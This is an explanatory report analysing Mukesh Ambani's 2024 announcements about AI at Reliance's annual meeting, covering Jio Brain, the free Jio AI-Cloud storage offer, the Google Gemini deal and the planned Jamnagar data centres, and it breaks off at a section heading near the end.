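# Mukesh Ambani's AI announcements at the August 2024 Reliance annual meeting

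## What Ambani announced and the reasoning behind it

On 29 August 2024, at Reliance Industries' 47th annual general meeting, held by video conference, chairman Mukesh Ambani told shareholders that the company would bring artificial intelligence to every Indian, under the slogan "AI Everywhere For Everyone". Ambani uses these meetings to launch products as well as to report results. Reliance is an Indian group with businesses in oil refining, chemicals, retail, media and telecoms. According to Reliance Industries' *Chairman's Statement* (2024), the published text of the speech, the group had a turnover of about $120 billion in the year to March 2024, and Jio, its telecoms and digital arm, had 490 million customers.

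The AI plan had three parts. Jio Brain is a set of tools for building and running AI, which Reliance planned to use first in its own businesses. Jio AI-Cloud offers Jio customers free online storage with AI features. Reliance also planned to build data centres at Jamnagar, the city in western India where it refines oil. They would have at least a gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) of power capacity and run on the company's own green electricity.

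In cloud computing, files and programs sit on a company's machines in a data centre, and users reach them over the internet. Inference is running a trained AI model to answer a request. A company pays to train a model before anyone uses it, then pays for inference every time somebody asks a question. Inference costs therefore grow with the number of users, which makes them especially important for a plan that aims to reach a whole country.

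Ambani had already promised AI for everyone at the August 2023 meeting, and in 2024 he told shareholders that Jio was on track to deliver it "just as we did with broadband". He relied heavily on that precedent. Jio launched in 2016, and by his account its customers in 2024 each used over 30 gigabytes of data a month, at a quarter of the world's average price and a tenth of the price in developed countries. In June 2026 he repeated the promise in almost the same form on behalf of Reliance Intelligence, the AI subsidiary that Reliance announced in 2025 (FinTech BizNews, *Reliance Intelligence Building AI Services In 22 Indian Languages*, 2026).

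Jio's record is decent evidence that Reliance can build something on a national scale and price it for people with little money. It is weaker evidence about AI, because Jio owned the network whose price it cut, whereas the 2024 plan relied on "leading global technology companies" to supply the most advanced models. Cheap data also has little bearing on whether a farmer gets good advice from an AI service.

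### The argument for Connected Intelligence

Ambani gave his reasoning late in the AI part of the speech, after most of the announcements that depend on it. Put in logical order, it runs like this:

1. AI should not be a luxury for a few, so it has to work on every device, including the cheapest.
2. Cheap devices cannot do the computing themselves. Ambani never quite states this, but the next step needs it.
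3. The AI and the user's data must therefore both sit in the cloud, where any device can reach them over fast broadband. Ambani calls this arrangement Connected Intelligence, and he described it as "the only way" to make sure that everyone benefits, whatever their income.
4. So every user first needs ample, affordable storage in the cloud.
5. Since the computing now happens in data centres, the country also needs cheap inference.

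The offer of up to 100 gigabytes of free storage for Jio users addresses the fourth step, and Ambani introduced it that way. The Jamnagar data centres address the fifth, along with smaller inference sites that Reliance planned to put on its own premises around the country. Ambani said he aimed for the lowest inference cost in the world.

The third step relies on broadband, which was mostly in place already. But Ambani said over 200 million Indians were still on 2G, which is far too slow for any of this. Jio sells them JioBharat, an entry-level 4G phone that costs less than a 2G phone. At the same meeting, Ambani's son Akash, who leads Jio, presented JioBharat as an example of Connected Intelligence already in use: the phone can handle payments, streaming and live television because Jio's servers do much of the processing.

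Jio Brain and the training scheme Ambani announced are separate from this chain. He brought up Jio Brain earlier, as a way for Reliance to start "in our own backyard" and perhaps sell the result to other companies later. The training scheme was an AI programme that Jio would develop with Jio Institute, a private university that Reliance backs, to supply Jio and India with AI specialists. He gave no student numbers or starting date for it.

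Every step in the argument requires phones, broadband, storage or computing, all of which Reliance sells or was about to sell. Ambani told the same audience that AI's potential as a source of growth was "enormous". This commercial interest is a good reason to examine closely the step that rules out the alternatives, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

### Does AI have to run in the cloud to reach cheap phones?

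A language model consists mainly of numbers called parameters, which the device running the model has to hold in memory. If engineers compress each parameter to half a byte, a model with seven billion parameters takes up 3.5 gigabytes, and one with one billion takes up half a gigabyte. Larger models, which are generally more capable, need far more.

Ambani's unstated premise that the cloud is the only way to put AI on cheap phones is surely right for JioBharat phones, which start at ₹999. It is less clearly right for the next class of device up. He told shareholders in 2024 that nearly all smartphones above ₹8,000 ($96) in India could use 5G, and a phone of that kind can probably hold the half-gigabyte model, though its answers would be slower and worse than a data centre's. Some useful kinds of AI need even less, and phones have for years been able to recognise speech, translate text and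 sort photos offline. The cloud therefore looks like the only way to put the biggest models on cheap phones, and close to the only way to put any language model on the very cheapest. But the premise is overstated for smaller models on slightly better phones, where designers can choose whether to use the cloud.

The claim about data is weaker. To answer a question, a model in a data centre has to receive only the question and any file it concerns. The user's other files can stay elsewhere. A farmer could send a photo of a diseased leaf and read the answer without storing anything in the data centre. Permanent storage allows a different service, in which the AI can search everything a person has saved, from any device, even after the phone is lost. Many people may want that, but the aim of reaching the poor does not require it, and they would have to hand over much more data than they would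 for a single question.

An AI that runs entirely in the cloud also leaves out people with no signal. In 2024 Ambani said that Jio's 5G network reached every corner of India. But Reliance Industries' *49th AGM Transcript* (2026) records Akash Ambani telling shareholders in June 2026 that there were still remote villages, islands and border outposts beyond Jio's reach, and that Jio wanted to serve them by satellite. Until it does, only a small model on the phone would work in those places.

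Reliance has since modified its 2024 idea slightly. In a keynote on 19 February 2026 at the India AI Impact Summit, a government-led conference in New Delhi, Ambani promised a nationwide layer of "edge" computing, meaning servers inside Jio's network and close to its users. FinTech BizNews' *AI Is Akshaya Patra, RIL To Invest Rs10 Tn* (2026) has the full text. In June the company said that inference at the network's edge would bring advanced AI to affordable devices. Edge servers shorten the distance data travels, which should make answers quicker, but the phone still does little of the computing and still needs a connection.

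### Farmers, teachers, doctors and shopkeepers

Ambani named four sectors he expected to gain the most from AI. "AI Farmers" would use intelligent tools to save water, control pests, plan around accurate weather forecasts and grow new crops. He expected this to permanently end the divide between India's modern cities and its countryside. "AI Teachers" would tailor lessons to each of 300 million students, and India would become the largest supplier of highly paid workers to other countries. "AI Doctors", available around the clock, would catch diseases early and give every Indian more years of good health. Simple devices linking the body to a computer would help, and he thought these would become as common as smartphones. "AI Vyapar" (*vyapar* is Hindi for trade) would automate routine tasks for small merchants, so that a shop owner in a small city could compete with firms anywhere.

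The label "AI Farmers" refers to people with better tools, while "AI Teachers" and "AI Doctors" seem to refer to software. Ambani also became more confident as he spoke. He said that AI "can assist doctors" in diagnosis, but a few paragraphs later he was saying what AI Doctors *will* do. He cited no trial and put no number on the expected gains in crop yields, learning or health. The closest he came to a deadline was saying that the change in education could come within a single generation. It would therefore be hard to hold anyone to these hopes.

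Services with similar aims turned up in 2026, under names that changed between February and June.

| Sector | August 2024 | February 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farming | AI Farmers | JioKrishi | JioKrishiIQ |
| Education | AI Teachers | JioShikshak | JioLearnIQ |
| Health care | AI Doctors | Jio ArogyaAI | JioHealthIQ |
| Small business | AI Vyapar | no named service | AI Vyapar |

The February descriptions were fairly concrete. JioShikshak was a teaching assistant in 22 languages. Jio ArogyaAI would give initial medical guidance in under five minutes on any phone, and JioKrishi would turn satellite images and weather data into spoken advice for 140 million farmers. A fourth service, JioBharatIQ, was a general voice companion, and it kept its name in June.

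It is less clear whether people were using any of these services. Ambani said in February that Jio had "already started" AI applications in these fields, which could mean either that the services were open to the public or that engineers had begun work on them. The summary in Digital Watch's *Keynote-Mukesh Dhirubhai Ambani* (2026) lists the education, health and farming services as launched. But four months later, Reliance Industries used the future tense for all five services in the June line-up, including AI Vyapar. It said, for example, that JioKrishiIQ "will help farmers" and that JioHealthIQ "will bring" health support closer to families. The company gave no launch dates or user numbers for any of the five. The June wording fits better with services still in development, at least on a national scale, though Reliance may have released some of them since.

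### Safeguards, and what Ambani has said about risk

The safeguards in the 2024 speech concern data. Ambani promised that Reliance would host its AI models and services in India, that they would comply fully with Indian data and privacy regulations, and that this would protect citizens' security and privacy. He also promised "the highest levels of privacy and security" for cloud storage.

The hosting promise concerns only where the servers are, so an American company's model running in Jamnagar would satisfy it. The legal promise was hard to assess at the time because India's parliament had passed the Digital Personal Data Protection Act in August 2023, but the government had still not brought it into force a year later. Neither promise covers accuracy, so an AI Doctor could give a wrong diagnosis while keeping every record in India and following every privacy rule.

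In the published text, Ambani does not mention accidents involving AI, criminal or other misuse, job losses from AI, or people losing control of AI systems. He opened by saying that the world offered "both hope and concern". He placed AI only under hope, calling it "perhaps the most transformative event in the evolution of the human race", and gave wars and the gap between rich and poor countries as the concerns. He came closest to discussing AI and jobs when he explained a slight fall in the number of people Reliance employs directly. Without naming AI, he attributed the fall to a worldwide change in employment caused by "technological interventions" and flexible business models, and added that total employment at the group had risen.

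The subject may still have come up after the speech, when twenty-six shareholders spoke. Reliance Industries' *Transcript- RIL AGM* (2024), the official record, omits their questions and Ambani's replies.

At the August 2025 meeting, Ambani returned to the change in employment and this time attributed it mainly to "AI and automation", according to Reliance Industries' *Chairman's Statement* (2025). He described the change as a move towards flexible work and expected Reliance's workforce to grow from nearly 680,000 to more than a million within a few years. In the same speech, he compared AI to Kamdhenu, the wish-granting cow of Hindu myth.

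Ambani spoke most fully about risk in his February 2026 keynote. He asked whether AI would concentrate power in a few hands, and described a bad outcome in which computing and data stay confined to rich countries while inequality widens between nations, within societies and across generations. He listed responsibility, security and trust among Jio's "core guarantees". He also said that Jio would "prove that AI does not take away jobs", but gave no evidence. He did not discuss accidents, misuse or loss of control in either the keynote or the 2024 speech. He did say that AI systems can now "learn, speak, analyse, move and produce autonomously", but he meant it as praise.

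Ambani proposes to counter concentrated power by building computing capacity in India and selling it cheaply. That would partly close the gap between countries. It would do less to reduce concentration inside India, because under Connected Intelligence one group would own the network, the stored data and the data centres.

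## Jio Brain, the AI platform for Reliance's own businesses

Aayush Bhatnagar, a senior vice president at Jio Platforms, the company through which Reliance holds its Jio business, announced Jio Brain on LinkedIn in January 2024. According to TelecomTV's *Jio Platforms unveils its ‘JioBrain’ AI platform*, hundreds of engineers had worked on it for two years, and Bhatnagar called it an addition to Jio's "5G/6G product line". In August, seven months after the announcement, some news outlets, including Business Today in *What is Reliance Industries' AI-powered Jio Brain?* (2024), mistakenly reported that Reliance had just launched the platform.

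Ambani's wording may have contributed to the mistake, since he told shareholders that Jio "is developing" a suite of tools for "the entire AI lifecycle", from collecting data to running a finished model. His speech added that Reliance would use the tools first and outside businesses later. Reliance Industries recorded that other companies in the group were already "starting to use" Jio's tools. Inc42's *Jio Platforms To Roll Out AI Service Platform ‘Jio Brain’ For Enterprises* went further than the speech and described tests in all the group's companies.

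This was more cautious than the January launch, when Jio pitched the platform to other companies. Soon after the 2024 meeting, TelecomTV's *Reliance Jio has AI on the brain* still described the platform as available to other network operators and large enterprises. Both accounts could be right if Jio was willing to take outside customers but didn't expect much business from them until it had results of its own to show.

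### How it works

In machine learning, software finds patterns in past data and uses them to make predictions about new data. A phone company has plenty of data, because its masts constantly report their traffic, temperature and faults. But the company also needs software to collect the data, train the models and pass their predictions to the equipment. Jio Brain packages that software so a company can add machine learning without rebuilding its existing systems.

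The platform takes in data through plug-in connectors, which Jio says can handle all standard sources and formats. Users can also add their own datasets and files. It then turns raw readings into "features", quantities that a model can use, such as the share of calls dropped in the last ten minutes. Jio says on its website that this happens on live data, so an operator doesn't have to prepare the data beforehand.

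Next, users set up a pipeline that checks the data, trains a model and puts it into service. Jio Brain automates part of this work by searching for the training settings that give the most accurate model. Users can also chain models, so that one model's output becomes the next one's input.

All this can happen in a central cloud or on edge servers close to the masts. Using edge servers avoids sending every reading across the country, while a central cloud has more computing power, and models there can be trained on data from the whole network.

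Jio Brain produces forecasts, alerts about unusual behaviour and instructions to other systems. Jio also advertises "closed-loop automation", in which software acts on a prediction, checks the effect and adjusts, without human intervention at each step.

Other programs use these functions through more than 500 application programming interfaces (APIs), which are fixed ways for one program to request data or an action from another. For example, a bank's developer could write a program that sends Jio Brain a recorded call and gets back a transcript, without knowing how the speech model works. The number of APIs doesn't measure how much they are used.

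At launch, Jio also offered large language models "as a service", meaning that customers send text to a model Jio hosts instead of buying computers to run one. Other services included speech translation, video generation, and writing and debugging code. Under "bring your own model", customers can run a model they already have, such as one for detecting fraud, on Jio Brain and use the platform's connectors and interfaces.

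Jio says the platform can run on any manufacturer's graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing. Nvidia dominates the GPU market, so a choice of supplier would help a buyer negotiate prices and cope with shortages. The launch reports contain no test results comparing different makers' chips.

### An illustration: a failing cell site

The following case is invented, but each step uses a function that Jio lists.

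1. A cooling fan starts to wear out at a mast outside a small town. The mast sends its temperature, power use and dropped calls to a nearby edge server.
2. A model on that server compares the readings with the site's usual pattern. The equipment is too hot for the amount of traffic it is carrying, so the model raises an alert.
3. A second model, which Jio trained centrally on past failures at thousands of sites, takes the alert as input and estimates that the radio will overheat within six hours.
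4. Jio Brain sends an instruction through an API to the system that controls the network. That system lowers the mast's power and moves some phones to neighbouring masts.
5. Another request books a repair visit, and a language model writes a short description of the fault for the engineer.
6. The software checks the next readings. If the mast is still heating up, it moves more traffic or calls a person.

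If all goes well, customers notice slightly slower data for an afternoon instead of losing their signal. The fourth step turns a prediction into an action, and TelecomTV reported that Jio had already connected Jio Brain to its network automation platform by the launch.

### Whose models does Jio Brain run?

Only the fifth step in the example needs a language model. The other steps can use much smaller models that work on network readings. Jio Brain is the software around these models, so Reliance can own the platform without having built everything that runs on it.

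Reliance doesn't appear to have shown its own language model in Jio Brain. Total Telecom listed an "enterprise and mobile-ready" language model service among the applications available at launch, but did not name the model behind it. Ambani said in the 2024 speech that Reliance had filed patents in large language models, but a company can apply for a patent on a method without having a competitive model, or even a finished one.

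Reliance Industries' annual report for the year to March 2026 suggests that Jio relies on outside AI models. The chapter on Jio, *Digital Services*, lists the company's proprietary technology, from 5G equipment to phone software and apps, but the list includes neither Jio Brain nor a language model. The AI offers in the same chapter use Google's Gemini for Jio customers and Meta's Llama for a joint venture that sells AI to businesses.

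Reliance may have language models it hasn't publicised. Using partners' models would also fit the 2024 plan, and a platform that accepts any model makes it easier to change suppliers.

### What is known about its use

The best evidence that Jio Brain is in use comes from the draft prospectus that Jio Platforms filed with India's securities regulator on 19 June 2026, before selling shares to the public. The company accepted legal responsibility for the document's accuracy. The share sale was worth ₹30,213 crore (about 302 billion rupees), according to IANS's *Jio Platforms shares trade nearly flat after strong listing* (2026), and trading began on 28 October.

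Outlook Money's *Straight Out Of Science Fiction* (2026) reports that the prospectus describes Jio Brain as a proprietary platform that Jio uses to automate network systems and engage customers. Gaurav's *Jio IPO* reports that the filing also lists AI-driven network automation through Jio Brain as a focus of research and development. Jio therefore uses the platform at least in its own network, but it is unclear how much of the network Jio Brain controls and how often it acts without a person's approval.

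Jio Brain's financial value is just as hard to see. In the prospectus's official summary, Jio Platforms reports all its business as a single segment, with revenue of ₹1.47 trillion in the year to March 2026, so investors can't tell what Jio Brain earns or saves. The company's operating profit margin (before interest, tax and depreciation) rose from 50.2% to 51.9% over two years, but average monthly revenue per customer also rose, from ₹182 to ₹214, which could easily explain the increase. The share of customers leaving each month rose slightly, from 1.5% to 1.7%, but that figure doesn't isolate the effect of AI either.

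Jio doesn't seem to have published a convincing measure of Jio Brain's benefits, such as hours of outage avoided or repair visits saved compared with similar sites that didn't use the platform. In its annual report, Reliance Industries mentions AI tools that optimise Jio's network and operations, but doesn't measure their benefit. Jio Platforms' *Jio Factsheet 2025* (2025) lists an industry award for cloud services and AI that names Jio Brain, but an award doesn't show how much the platform improved operations.

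There is less evidence of Jio Brain's use in the rest of the group, which Ambani said in 2024 was just starting to use it. In June 2026 he told shareholders that AI was improving yields and reducing energy use in Reliance's oil-to-chemicals business. FinTech BizNews highlighted the claim but gave no figure, and it isn't clear that the software involved was Jio Brain.

Jio Brain has no known outside customers either. *Jio Platforms developing cloud-based AI PC for seamless consumer access* repeats Jio's pitch that Jio Brain saves enterprises from paying for expensive infrastructure, but names no enterprise that has bought it. Reliance's 2025–26 annual report lists the technologies the company wants to sell to phone companies abroad, including its 5G core, home broadband equipment and television set-top box, but not Jio Brain.

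Reliance may have left selling AI to outsiders to other parts of the group. DT Next's *Reliance targets next growth wave through AI, satellite internet* quotes Ambani in June 2026 on building a profitable AI business for "consumers, enterprises, and governments", in reference to Reliance Intelligence, the group's newer AI subsidiary. Jio Platforms still has its own plans for business customers. One of the five growth strategies in the prospectus summary is to build "autonomous platforms" for connectivity and other industries. Jio Brain would be an obvious basis for these, although the summary doesn't mention it.

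### The Open Telecom AI Platform

On 3 March 2025, at the Mobile World Congress in Barcelona, Jio Platforms announced a plan for an Open Telecom AI Platform with the chip designer AMD and the network equipment makers Cisco and Nokia. According to AMD (2025), the platform would add a central layer of AI to manage a phone company's whole operation, from radio masts and data routing to security and data centres. These areas often use equipment from different suppliers, which makes it hard to trace a fault that starts in one area and causes trouble in another.

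The partners planned to combine large language models, smaller ones for telecoms, conventional machine learning and "agentic" AI, in which models plan and carry out a series of steps. Each operator could choose its own language model. Jio would be the first customer, and the resulting design would serve as a template for operators elsewhere. The partners expected lower costs and better security, but gave no targets, budget or launch date.

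Much of the Open Telecom AI Platform overlaps with Jio Brain, which also automates networks and accepts different models. The announcement doesn't mention Jio Brain, so Jio Brain could become part of the new platform, compete with it or be replaced by it. Jio, as the first customer, would at least test the platform on a large scale. But neither the 2025–26 annual report's chapter on Jio nor the summary of the draft prospectus mentions the platform, and there is no public sign that it has entered service. OTel 2.0, a telecoms language model that AMD (2026) announced with AT&T and Microsoft, is a separate project despite its similar name.

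### What happens if the models are wrong?

In the draft prospectus, Jio warns investors that "any shortcomings in training data could lead to inaccurate or biased outputs". It adds that these could harm its operations, customers' experience or standing with regulators, Outlook Money reports.

Suppose Jio had trained the second model mostly on city sites with steady electricity. At a rural mast where the power often dips, the model might mistake an ordinary dip for a fault and move phones off healthy equipment. Or it might miss a real fault because it had seen too few like it. Repair records could also introduce bias. If engineers used to reach wealthy districts first, a model trained on those records might keep sending them there first, and villages would wait longer for no technical reason.

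Automation makes such errors more serious because a faulty model can repeat its mistake wherever the same conditions occur, and in a closed loop the software may act before anyone has looked at the prediction. If it wrongly moves traffic away from many masts at once, neighbouring masts can become overloaded, and the overload then looks like a new fault to correct. Operators can reduce the danger by limiting how many sites the software may change at a time, requiring approval for large changes and keeping a quick way to undo them. Jio's public descriptions of Jio Brain don't specify which of these safeguards it uses.

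Jio had 524.4 million customers in March 2026, so even a regional failure would affect many people. Gaurav, citing the prospectus, reports that 5G mobile and wireless home broadband failed in Gujarat for about two hours in the year to March 2026, and that service was briefly interrupted in Kerala the year before. Gaurav does not link either outage to AI. Under Connected Intelligence, an outage would also cut people off from the AI services.

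Jio sounded less worried in November 2022, when it responded to the telecom regulator's consultation on AI. Reliance Jio (2022) said that privacy violations, discrimination and biased results were problems for every industry, and that existing oversight made the risks "minimal" in telecoms. The difference in tone is weak evidence that Jio changed its mind, because companies have reason to play down risks to a regulator and to list as many as they can for investors, who might otherwise sue. But Jio's circumstances had changed by 2026, when it was using Jio Brain to automate its network.

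## Free cloud storage and AI features for Jio customers

In August 2024, Ambani announced that Jio users would get up to 100 gigabytes of free cloud storage for photos, videos, documents and other files under the Jio AI-Cloud Welcome Offer. The offer would start at Diwali, the Hindu festival of lights, which fell at the end of October that year. Reliance Industries promised "the most affordable prices in the market" for additional storage. Ambani didn't give those prices, explain who might get less than 100 gigabytes, or commit to keeping the storage free for any length of time.

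Jio's 100 free gigabytes were generous compared with what other services offered. According to Smartprix's *How to Redeem Jio Cloud 100 GB Storage for Free*, Google gave users 15 gigabytes free and charged ₹1,300 a year for 100. Apple and Microsoft gave 5 gigabytes free, as Jio had before. At about three megabytes a photo, 100 gigabytes holds over 30,000 photos, so most people would take years to fill it unless they shot a lot of video.

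### How Jio could promise so much space

If all 490 million Jio customers had filled 100 gigabytes each, the company would have had to store 49 billion gigabytes, or 49 exabytes, about a fifth of all the data its network carried in the year to March 2026. The 50 million users who had registered by December 2025 could fill at most 5 exabytes.

The real amount is almost certainly much smaller. Many customers never sign up for this kind of offer, and most who sign up leave a lot of their space empty. A provider can therefore buy drives as files arrive instead of when people join. If thousands of people save the same video, the provider may also be able to store one copy and link every account to it. But it needs spare copies of everything in case a drive fails.

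If the 50 million users stored 10 gigabytes each and Jio kept three copies of the data, it would need 1.5 exabytes of drives, less than a third of the space it had promised those users. The 10 gigabytes is a guess, because Jio doesn't seem to have published how much people store. Use could grow faster than Jio planned for, though the words "up to" in its offer give it some room to provide less.

### Rollout and user numbers

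The offer opened, but it isn't clear whether Jio met the Diwali date. According to an undated Smartprix guide, both prepaid and postpaid customers could claim it in MyJio, the app they use to manage their accounts, and then reach their files through a website or apps for Android and Apple devices. Reliance Industries listed the service, now spelled JioAICloud, among its new offerings in its annual report for the year to March 2025.

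The first AI features were a scanner for paper documents and a tool that removes the background from a picture. By December 2025, Jio had added automatic file sorting and extended the service's voice search to Gujarati and Marathi. Voice search and file sorting are closer to what Ambani had described because they work on everything a person has saved.

Jio may have reduced its cloud storage offer by November 2026. Mathrubhumi's *ജിയോ റീചാർജിൽ വൻ മാറ്റം* (2026), a Malayalam news report on Jio's prepaid plans, includes "JioAICloud 50GB storage plan" among its search keywords. This suggests that some plans came with half the original maximum, but it is weak evidence, and Jio may still have offered 100 gigabytes elsewhere.

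Jio AI-Cloud had 50 million registered users in December 2025, after a campaign aimed at young people and students, according to FinTech BizNews' *Jioaicloud Grows Its User Base With 50 Mn Users* (2026), which reproduces Reliance's quarterly results. That was just under a tenth of Jio's customers. The total may include people who opened an account and never returned to it. Reliance doesn't appear to have published the number of active users, meaning those who used the service within a set period, usually a month.

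The gap between the two can be large. In June 2026, Reliance Industries told shareholders that MyJio had over 600 million users. Jio had only 524 million customers, so the total presumably includes old or duplicate accounts. The draft prospectus gives MyJio an average of 215.9 million monthly active users in the year to March 2026, as Gaurav reports, or about 36% of the 600 million. The same ratio would give Jio AI-Cloud 18 million active users. This is only a rough guide, because people have to open MyJio to top up their phones, whereas a storage app can back up photos for months without being opened.

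### Recording and transcribing phone calls

After the speech, Akash Ambani and Kiran Thomas, a senior Jio executive, demonstrated some uses for the cloud. The most original was JioPhonecall AI, which Akash described as "a new service that we are developing". He explained it step by step:

1. During a call, the user adds JioPhonecall AI's own phone number, as if adding another person.
2. After a welcome message, the user presses 1 to start recording and transcribing. The service announces from time to time that it is recording, so that everyone on the call knows.
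3. Pressing 2 pauses the transcription, for instance while the callers discuss something else. The service announces the pause at intervals too.
4. Pressing 1 again resumes the transcription, and pressing 3 ends it.

Jio would save the recording, the transcript, and any summary or translation in the user's cloud storage, and the user could search or share them later.

The phone only has to make a conference call, so the design could work on a very basic handset with no app. Akash also presented it as a way to help people with impaired hearing. They could use a transcript to check afterwards what somebody had said, but they would need on-screen captions to follow a conversation as it happened, and neither presenter mentioned captions.

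There is no sign that Jio ever released JioPhonecall AI. In June 2026 it showed shareholders a similar service, Jio Call Agent. The agent joins a call when a customer says "Hey Jio". It can tell up to ten speakers apart, transcribe what they say in their own language, and send everyone a summary with reminders. It can also order food, book a cab or reserve a table during the call.

Jio advertised the new agent as having "no number to add", which removed the central step of the 2024 design. TechRepublic's *Mukesh Ambani’s Reliance AI Roadmap Puts Jio CallAgent Inside the Network* (2026) describes it as part of the network, with no separate app. Jio doesn't seem to have explained how the two services are related. Jio Call Agent looks like a second attempt at the same idea, with the ability to run errands added, rather than the old service renamed. Business Today's *Jio Call Agent to bring AI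 assistant into phone calls* (2026) predicted a rollout later in the year, but there is no clear evidence that it had begun by early December.

### Televisions and JioBharat phones

Jio's television set-top box already had a voice assistant, Hello Jio, before the 2024 meeting. Akash said Jio had recently improved it with generative AI. Viewers could press a microphone button on the remote, ask for action films and get a single list of results from several streaming apps. They could also use the assistant to change channels, open apps or turn up the volume.

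Hello Jio was now part of Jio TvOS, a new operating system for the box with its own app store and controls for lights, air conditioners and security systems. Free Press Journal's *Mukesh Ambani Announces Jio AI Cloud Welcome Offer* (2024) called TvOS "newly launched", but it is unclear how many boxes received it. Reliance Industries' 2025–26 annual report lists Jio TeleOS but not TvOS among its operating systems, so Jio may have renamed or replaced TvOS.

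JioBharat phones were on sale before the meeting, and Ambani said nearly half of 2G customers upgrading their phones chose one. Akash included JioBharat among the ways Jio was bringing "advanced AI" to every Indian, but none of the features he listed, such as payments and live television, is AI.

It is also unclear whether JioBharat owners could use the free storage. Smartprix lists only the Android and Apple apps and the website, and JioBharat runs its own operating system. Unless Jio made another version or the website works on such a small phone, the first step in Ambani's plan to bring AI to cheap devices excluded Jio's own entry-level handset.

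### Google's free AI plan

On 30 October 2025, Reliance and Google announced a much larger giveaway. According to Reliance Industries' *Reliance and Google Partner to Accelerate India’s AI Revolution* (2025), eligible Jio users would get Google's AI Pro plan free for 18 months. The plan included greater access to Gemini, Google's main AI model, as well as tools for making images and video, a research assistant and 2 terabytes (2,000 gigabytes) of storage. The companies valued the offer at ₹35,100 per person, or ₹1,950 a month.

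The offer was first open to customers aged 18 to 25 on unlimited 5G plans, and the companies said it would "swiftly expand to include every Jio customer nationwide". Three weeks later Jio removed the age limit, according to Free Press Journal's *Jio Upgrades Free 18-Month Gemini AI Pro Offer* (2025), but kept the 5G condition. Only about half of Jio's customers used 5G in March 2026, and the rest would have needed a new plan and often a new phone.

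In June 2026 Reliance told shareholders that the Google plan was "already accessible free of cost" to hundreds of millions of Jio users. In its annual report for the year to March, it wrote of providing the plan to "millions". Both statements could be true if most eligible customers never activated the plan, which would also help explain how Google could afford the storage. If all 268 million of Jio's 5G users had filled 2 terabytes each, Google would have needed to store 536 exabytes.

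The storage had grown to 5,000 gigabytes by October 2026, according to Punjabi Jagran's *Jio ਦਾ ਧਮਾਕੇਦਾਰ 36 ਦਿਨਾਂ ਵਾਲਾ ਪਲਾਨ* (2026). Chouhan's *Jio Discontinues Free Google AI Pro Subscription for New Users* (2026) reports that within a month Jio had withdrawn the offer from new prepaid customers and replaced it with a subscription to Canva, a graphic design service. People who had already activated the Google plan could keep it for their full 18 months if they stayed on an unlimited 5G plan costing ₹349 or more. The earliest subscriptions will run out at the end of April 2027.

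The deal put a larger competitor to Jio AI-Cloud in Jio's own app. MyJio customers could claim 100 gigabytes from Jio or 2,000 from Google, whose offer included Gemini, one of the leading AI models. Jio may have expected Gemini to sell more 5G plans than its own storage app could. Google also had a stake in Jio's success, since it owned 7.73% of Jio Platforms in June 2026. Jio hasn't abandoned its own service, but when the free Google subscriptions end, customers who have stored 5,000 gigabytes with Google won't be able to move most of their files into Jio's 100-gigabyte allowance.

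The Google deal fits Ambani's plan to bring in other companies' models, but it is harder to reconcile with his promise to host AI in India. Reliance and Google didn't specify in their announcement where Google would process Jio customers' questions or keep their files. Reliance promised "sovereign hosting within India" in June 2026, but that promise was about services for businesses.

Customers who remember Ambani's 2024 speech could reasonably expect his promise to cover Google AI Pro, since Reliance presents the deal as part of its effort to bring AI to everyone. On a narrow reading, though, the promise covered only AI that Reliance hosts, and Google AI Pro is Google's product. If Google handles customers' data abroad, the most capable AI that Jio has given them lacks the protection Ambani advertised.

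### Privacy and call recording

As a phone company, Jio already knows whom its customers call and roughly where they are, and Jio AI-Cloud can also give it their photos and private files. The app also gives access to DigiLocker, the government's service for storing identity cards and other official documents. Smartprix reports that backup of the phone's gallery starts as soon as a customer activates the app, though the customer can turn this off.

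AI makes the privacy problem harder to solve. Some storage services encrypt files so that only the customer holds the key, but then software in a data centre can't search or sort the customer's photos. To run AI in the cloud, as Connected Intelligence requires, Jio's systems need access to customers' files.

Ambani's 2024 promise on privacy relied partly on Indian law. The government has since issued detailed rules under the 2023 data protection act, but they will not take full effect until May 2027, according to Reliance's annual report. Until then, customers have to rely more on Jio's own policies.

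Recording a call also affects the person at the other end, who may not be a Jio customer. JioPhonecall AI's repeated announcements would have let that person object or hang up, but such notice is weaker than consent because the user could start recording without asking anyone. Jio promised that Jio Call Agent would join calls "always only with your consent", and TelecomTalk reports that the user must give permission first. It isn't clear whether everyone else on the call must also agree.

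The phrase "Hey Jio" is also a problem because no app on the phone listens for it, so software in the network presumably has to monitor a call before anyone summons the agent. Jio could limit this monitoring to customers who have switched the feature on and discard the audio at once, but it doesn't seem to have explained publicly what it will do. In *Reliance Jio FY26 Results*, Verma warns investors that future government policy on privacy or AI could affect the agent's rollout.

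### Do the free offers tie customers in?

Smartprix advised readers to be cautious about the free 100 gigabytes, because Jio might charge for the space later and moving everything elsewhere could be difficult. Downloading 100 gigabytes would use more than two months of the average Jio customer's data. Ambani's promise of the lowest prices in the market partly addresses the concern about later charges, but Smartprix found that Jio had not disclosed what it would charge.

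The Google offer gives customers a stronger reason to stay, because anyone who leaves Jio or moves to a cheaper plan risks losing the subscription. TelecomTalk's *Jio AI Offer with Google Now Live for Everyone* reminded readers filling up their 2 terabytes that the free period would end. The Google plan would then cost ₹1,950 a month, more than five times as much as the cheapest qualifying phone plan. The companies did announce the 18-month limit at the start, and Jio publishes the ₹349 minimum on its website.

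Competition gives customers some protection. Airtel, Jio's main rival, began offering a free year of Perplexity Pro, an AI search service, in July 2025. From 4 November, OpenAI gave everyone in India a free year of ChatGPT Go, a cheaper version of its paid chatbot, as Das reported in *Analytics India Magazine*. OpenAI's offer wasn't tied to a phone company, so Jio customers could accept it and still leave Jio.

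But an Indian start-up that has to charge for its assistant from the first month can't easily compete with three free ones, even if its product is better in, say, Marathi. That pressure may now be easing. Business Today's *ChatGPT Go, Gemini Pro, Perplexity Pro* (2026) reports that ChatGPT Go renews at ₹399 a month after the free year unless the customer cancels.

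## The Jamnagar data centres, green power and the cost of running AI

Ambani planned to make inference cheap by having Reliance build the data centres and generate the electricity itself. He said in 2024 that the Jamnagar sites would be "powered entirely by Reliance's green energy". Reliance Industries gave no opening date or budget for them or for the smaller inference sites elsewhere in India. It described capacity only as "gigawatt-scale", which implies a target of at least one gigawatt.

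### What Reliance has built so far

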